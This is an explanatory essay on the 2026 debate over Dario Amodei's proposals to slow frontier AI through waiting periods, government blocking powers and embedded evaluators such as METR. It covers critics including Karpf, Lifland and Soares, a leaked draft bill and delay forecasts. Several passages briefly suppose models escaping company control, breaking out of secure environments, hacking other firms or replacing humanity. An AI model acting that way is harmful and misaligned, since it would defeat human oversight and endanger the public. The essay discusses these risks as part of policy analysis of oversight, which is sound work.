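Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research and development. Unlike a training-compute threshold, which concerns the size of a single model, this cap would also limit the experiments companies run to find better methods. Amodei preferred to block models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match. His approach would let a careful company continue, but officials would have to judge whether it had been careful enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature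 for that. Under a cap, officials would only need to measure computation, though companies could still get more out of the same amount as their methods improved.

### Who would supervise Anthropic?

David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, published the most detailed criticism from outside the safety movement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believed his concern was sincere, but wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In a summary for his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

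Karpf thought that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. That is probably true, but any law that copies the best existing practice would benefit the companies that already follow it, and skipping the tests does not make a rival's model safer. The objection matters more if Anthropic's practices are inadequate, because a law based on them would then make a low standard official.

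Karpf worried most about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth as much to apply for a job there eventually. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, and from the same investors, he thought they would hardly be independent. This reminded him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

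Karpf exaggerated in writing that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. The September essay had already called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. In the November essay, Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Until a law passes, though, Anthropic's promise is voluntary, and Karpf's comparison with the banks fully applies.

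The evaluator Amodei named was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates AI incidents. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

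METR's own reports give some idea of how much independence it has had:

- On 1 September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic paid nothing for the work, but it supplied most of the evidence and could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.
- In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report under terms agreed before the promise of embedded evaluators. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.
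- For an assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic gave it much more access, so that it could study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, and it did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers.

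METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic had fully captured would be very unlikely to publish this. But readers can't check METR's reasoning when most of the best evidence is missing, and METR has no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

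Amodei had conceded part of the problem in the September essay, writing of Anthropic's own safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (noted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Because of the redactions, Anthropic kept much of that choice even after METR came in to check.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, pointed to a remedy that would not depend on Anthropic's consent. According to Karpf, she argued that the FTC could already do much more to enforce the law and hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. This approach would help people whom a product has already hurt, but it would be less useful against a model that escapes control inside a company, because the FTC would mostly be acting after the damage. Amodei wrote in November that a new law should not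 weaken liability and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued, but that liability alone was not enough.

Timnit Gebru describes billionaires who promise utopia from their own machine and apocalypse from anyone else's. Amodei's essays partly fit that description, since he expects AI to cure most major diseases and fears that authoritarian states will build it first, but he also says his own company could build it too fast. If such machines are a fantasy, as Gebru believes, his case for pacing fails, whereas Karpf's criticism applies however capable AI becomes.

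None of Amodei's main measures targets discrimination, working conditions or environmental damage. In September he listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but a waiting period or a team of evaluators would do little for people who had lost their jobs to AI.

### The leaked bill

In October, between the two essays, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft angered many people who worried about catastrophe, including some of the company's likely allies. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry".

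*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. Before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the opinion of the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research.

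The table compares the draft with what Amodei proposed six weeks later. Some details of the draft come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the companies may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
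| When the government can block a model | If a court finds an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | If the risk to the public is unacceptable, after a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier models | Mostly overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

The two kinds of critic reacted to the draft in unusually similar ways. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This is nearly the same as Karpf's argument about Arthur Andersen, but it came from critics who worried mainly about catastrophe.

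Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language but did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

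The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had praised the July letter, objected to the draft bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He argued that legislators usually treat a company's draft as its opening request, so a weak draft suggests that the company would accept an even weaker law. The November essay addresses much of this criticism, which may well have led Amodei to change his position. But an essay is easier to write than a bill, and "most areas" leaves plenty of room for Anthropic to ask Congress to override particular state laws.

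### Soares on what the July letter left unsaid

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went through the July letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed, called it progress, and welcomed its warning about automated AI research and its clear request for help. But he thought it understated the danger.

It opens by saying that AI could help create a far better future, though "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was an odd way to describe a technology when experts' estimates of the chance that it will destroy civilisation range from 2% to more than 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about whether a bridge was safe, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising how it might improve commutes.

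He also disliked the letter's proposed uses for the extra time: addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. "Emerging risks" could mean models that break out of secure environments and hack other companies, or machines that replace humanity, and he suspected the wording let readers think of the first while the signatories meant the second. He considered security measures futile once AI began to improve itself in earnest. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

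Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought that many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". The signers' comments support this. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. The wording was vague enough for both to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers want a slowdown.

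### How much time would pacing buy?

Lifland supported more of Amodei's November proposals than he opposed. He backed the risk assessments, mandatory tests and embedded evaluators. He also agreed that the government should be able to block models, because he trusted officials more than companies to weigh the public's interests, though he expected many problems. He was excited about waiting periods but wanted longer ones.

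Lifland disagreed with Amodei about the overall plan. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland believed this would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

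The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland used it to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
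|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The delays are modest because a company's researchers keep working during the wait, using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Each later model then arrives a little late, so the total delay can exceed a single wait.

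Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The comparison is fair, since Amodei set the standard himself. But his whole programme might still meet it, because an agency could lengthen the wait and the government could also block models.

Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the training run that starts in January should begin from a better position than one in November would have. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since six weeks can use up a good part of a company's lead over its rivals and still make almost no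 difference to when anyone builds a dangerous model.

All these forecasts depend on one model of a process nobody has yet fully observed. Lifland's figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and he generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The comparison between measures is more reliable than the exact number of days because the forecasts share the same assumptions.

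Mowshowitz raised a different problem with Anthropic's strategy. Amodei says the company can pull rivals towards better safety practices by competing with them, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that this works best if Anthropic leads the industry. He admits that leading also speeds the industry up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. He still strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability.

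### The people who wanted no slowdown

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. He called the fears behind it a "sick conspiracy", said that slowing down would help China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His government later moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

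In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That is too sweeping, given Altman's promise in September and Lifland's support for most of the specific measures.

Opponents of a slowdown were also very active online. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston dates the start of their campaign to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon's posts had 173 million views within about two weeks. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called safety advocates a cult or tied them to the "woke left". Others criticised METR or said that existing liability law made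 new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

Johnston concluded that much of the campaign came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Andreessen Horowitz and the super PAC network Leading the Future. He acknowledged that well-funded groups spread warnings about AI too. He also found many posts by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as company hype.

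Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation joined the criticism, but not that anyone paid for or coordinated the posts. Coxon's announcement and Amodei's essay were big news, and people who already disliked AI safety would have attacked them anyway. Johnston also found the accounts by searching for these arguments, so his sample can't show how common such interests are among all critics of the proposed slowdown.

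Two of these arguments resemble ones made by people who want stricter regulation. Gyges also criticised METR, but for being unable to restrain Anthropic. Khan also wanted to use existing law, but she wanted the government to use its powers more aggressively. The campaign's supporters wanted Anthropic and its rivals to face fewer restraints. A legislator who heard only that METR was not independent, or that liability law already existed, would have trouble telling which side the speaker was on.

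### How the dispute had changed since 2023

The Future of Life Institute could only ask companies to stop training for six months, and none did. In 2026 Anthropic could delay its own training, but only for one model and by six weeks. Yudkowsky had already thought six months was too short, so people who share his fears were unlikely to accept six weeks, even from a company that bore the cost of the delay itself.

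In 2023, critics had to guess at motives, such as whether Musk had signed the pause letter to slow down a competitor. In 2026, they could compare Anthropic's promises with its conduct. The evidence included a leaked bill, METR's notes on what Anthropic had redacted, and a share sale that went ahead during the debate. Some of the evidence favored the company, such as the training delay and METR's freedom to disagree in public.

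The near-term argument had changed too. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had mainly complained that the 2023 letter exaggerated what AI could do. Karpf could criticize the September essay without addressing that question, because it came from a company that wanted to influence the rules for its own product. He was in effect repeating the complaint of Lazar and colleagues that company heads wanted to profit from the danger and also be trusted to control it.

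Karpf and Lifland both thought governments, not companies, should have the final say over whether a company is being safe enough. But Lifland wanted AI research and development to pause while governments negotiated, whereas Karpf wanted regulators whom the industry had not chosen and penalties too severe for a company to ignore.
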